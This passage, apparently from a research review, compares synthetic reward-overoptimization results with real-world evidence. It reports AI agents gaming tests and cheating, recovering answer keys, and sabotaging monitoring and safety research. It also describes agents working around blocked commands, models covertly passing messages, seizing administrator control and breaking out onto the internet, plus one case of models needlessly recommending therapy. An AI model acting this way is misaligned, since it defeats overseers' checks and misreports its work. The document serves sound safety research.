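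Other cases involve agents that work around restrictions. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get the same result with different commands. At OpenAI, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in July 2026. It removed the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They later broke out onto the internet and attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

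These cases prove that hacking occurs without planted loopholes, but a collection of known incidents cannot show how often. Several evaluators have published rates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a pilot assessment in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article about the assessment, reports that it found 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their task or deceived their operators, and cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks.

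METR also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode. In this benchmark, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, according to METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026). Rogero's review also cites rates from two other groups. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The research organization Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false reports of success and attempts to weaken monitoring.

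| Setting | What the evaluator counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's hardest tasks | Successful runs that involved cheating | 16% |
| Early MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.6 | Runs with an attempt to hack | About 80% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Successful repairs that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
| Real coding sessions | Transcripts with flagrant or highly consequential cheating | Nearly 2% |

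Only the last row describes ordinary use, and it covers only severe cases. The other three rows describe tests, although the tests' weaknesses were accidental. The percentages also have different denominators. If an agent succeeds in a quarter of its runs, cheating in 16% of successes amounts to 4% of all runs, plus an unknown number of runs in which it tried to cheat and failed. Failed attempts can outnumber successful ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 made 18 attempts to recover the answer key on BrowseComp, a web-search test, and only two succeeded.

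The published rate of reward hacking also depends on how thoroughly evaluators search for it, as it does in benchmarks with planted loopholes. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), evaluators first looked for suspiciously high scores by OpenAI's o3 on a set of research tasks. They found hacks in three families of tasks, so they read every run in those families and found far more, because many attempted hacks had failed and so had not produced high scores. On another set of tasks, where scores could not exceed 1, they had a second model flag suspicious runs. Both the score check and the second model flagged many runs that were not hacks.

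The same METR study tested whether instructions reduce hacking. The model hacked in 80% of runs with no warning, 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer would have intended, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 70% when asked not to reward hack. If each figure comes from 20 runs, as the multiples of five suggest, the standard errors are about 5 to 10 points, so none of the instructions clearly changed the rate. In ImpossibleBench, however, a stricter prompt sharply reduced cheating by both o3 and GPT-5.

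Evidence also conflicts on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero notes that they generally did in Cursor's tests, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and in ImpossibleBench, except for Claude. *SpecBench*, a benchmark of long coding tasks, found less hacking among more capable models. A stronger model can find more exploits, but it needs them less when it can solve the task honestly.

Studies agree more closely that learning to hack can lead to other misbehaviour. Anthropic found that models which learned to hack during training also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so testing only on chats would have missed it.

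### How the synthetic predictions compare

The outside evidence supports the synthetic experiments unevenly:

| Synthetic finding | Evidence from people or real training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The gold reward rises, then falls | Human preference did the same in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | Supported |
| The curve follows a particular formula | Human ratings fit a similar formula up to 0.1 nats | Untested where the decline occurs |
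| Larger reward models resist longer | Bai and colleagues found this with a second reward model as judge | Partly supported |
| Fresh labels from improved policies help | Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy | Supported |
| PPO beats best-of-n and simpler training methods | Human judges gave the same order in AlpacaFarm | Supported by one small comparison |
| Ensembles beat a single reward model | Models, not people, judged the main comparisons | Untested |
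| Agents hack at a given rate | Rates run from nearly 2% to about 80%, with different tasks and definitions | Rates do not carry over |
| Harder tasks lead to more hacking | METR found a similar pattern in 2026 | Supported, but only in tests |
| More capable policies hack more | Comparisons of released models disagree | Mixed |
| Stricter instructions sharply reduce hacking | Instructions made no clear difference in METR's 2025 test | Contradicted as a general rule |
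| Closing known loopholes removes most hacking | Agents at two laboratories found other routes | Contradicted for some capable agents |

The most important gap is the lack of a check on the ranking of remedies, because developers are most likely to act on that ranking. In causal inference, methods that performed best on simulated data often did not perform best on real data, so a ranking from a gold model needs its own check. Cost does not explain why this check is missing. Detecting a 55% win rate at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons. Comparing the final policies from four remedies in all six pairings would therefore take about 2,400 human judgments, which would cost about $720 at the price AlpacaFarm paid crowdworkers. Repeating the training with several random seeds would cost more, but researchers already need those runs for the synthetic comparison.

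### What judges reward and what people want

Human judges can expose the errors that a gold model shares with a proxy, but they make errors of their own. The score h that people give an answer can be split into two parts,

h = w + j,

where w is what they would want with enough time and information, and j is the error in their judgment. A reward model that learns from them inherits j, and so does a gold model, so j cancels from any comparison between them, like other shared errors. This j is the gap between what judges reward and what people want, and no gold model trained on human choices can measure it.

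Wen, Zhong and colleagues could measure the gap between human approval and correctness only because their tasks had answers from a more reliable source than the judges. For the reading questions, three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct choice. In the programming task, human approval rose by 14.3 points while correctness hardly changed. If the same judges had been the only measure, nearly all of that rise would have looked like progress.

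The gap also appears in ordinary preference data. Bai and colleagues describe a test question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance, and the other is detailed and confident but subtly wrong. Their reward models scored the second much higher. Earlier in the project, policies had learned to respond to any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Crowdworkers had accurately labeled the more harmful of two replies, as asked, but the developers also wanted good replies, and the labels contained little information about what those would be.

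Wang and colleagues describe every reward as a compression of human aims that gives the same score to behaviours people would distinguish. A judge who looks only at the conclusion can give full marks to both a valid proof and an invented argument. Programmed rewards have this problem too, since a test suite gives the same score to a general solution and to one that only passes the tests.

Adding raters does not necessarily help, because averaging does not remove the mistakes that most people make. Choi and colleagues therefore define their gold standard as an average of human ratings and do not claim that it is a text's true quality. For the same reason, high agreement is only weak evidence that ratings are correct. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This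 shows that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard, but not that readers would share it. Stiennon and colleagues say that the groups affected should help set the standard for tasks on which people disagree about what is good.

Researchers can estimate part of the gap by giving some judges more time, the original sources and tools for checking, then comparing their verdicts with those of judges who worked quickly. If the difference grows as optimization continues, the policy is learning to exploit hurried judgment. For advice or software, researchers can also check later whether the answer worked. Careful judges can still miss the same errors, and outcomes take time to appear, but both checks use information that the original labels did not contain.
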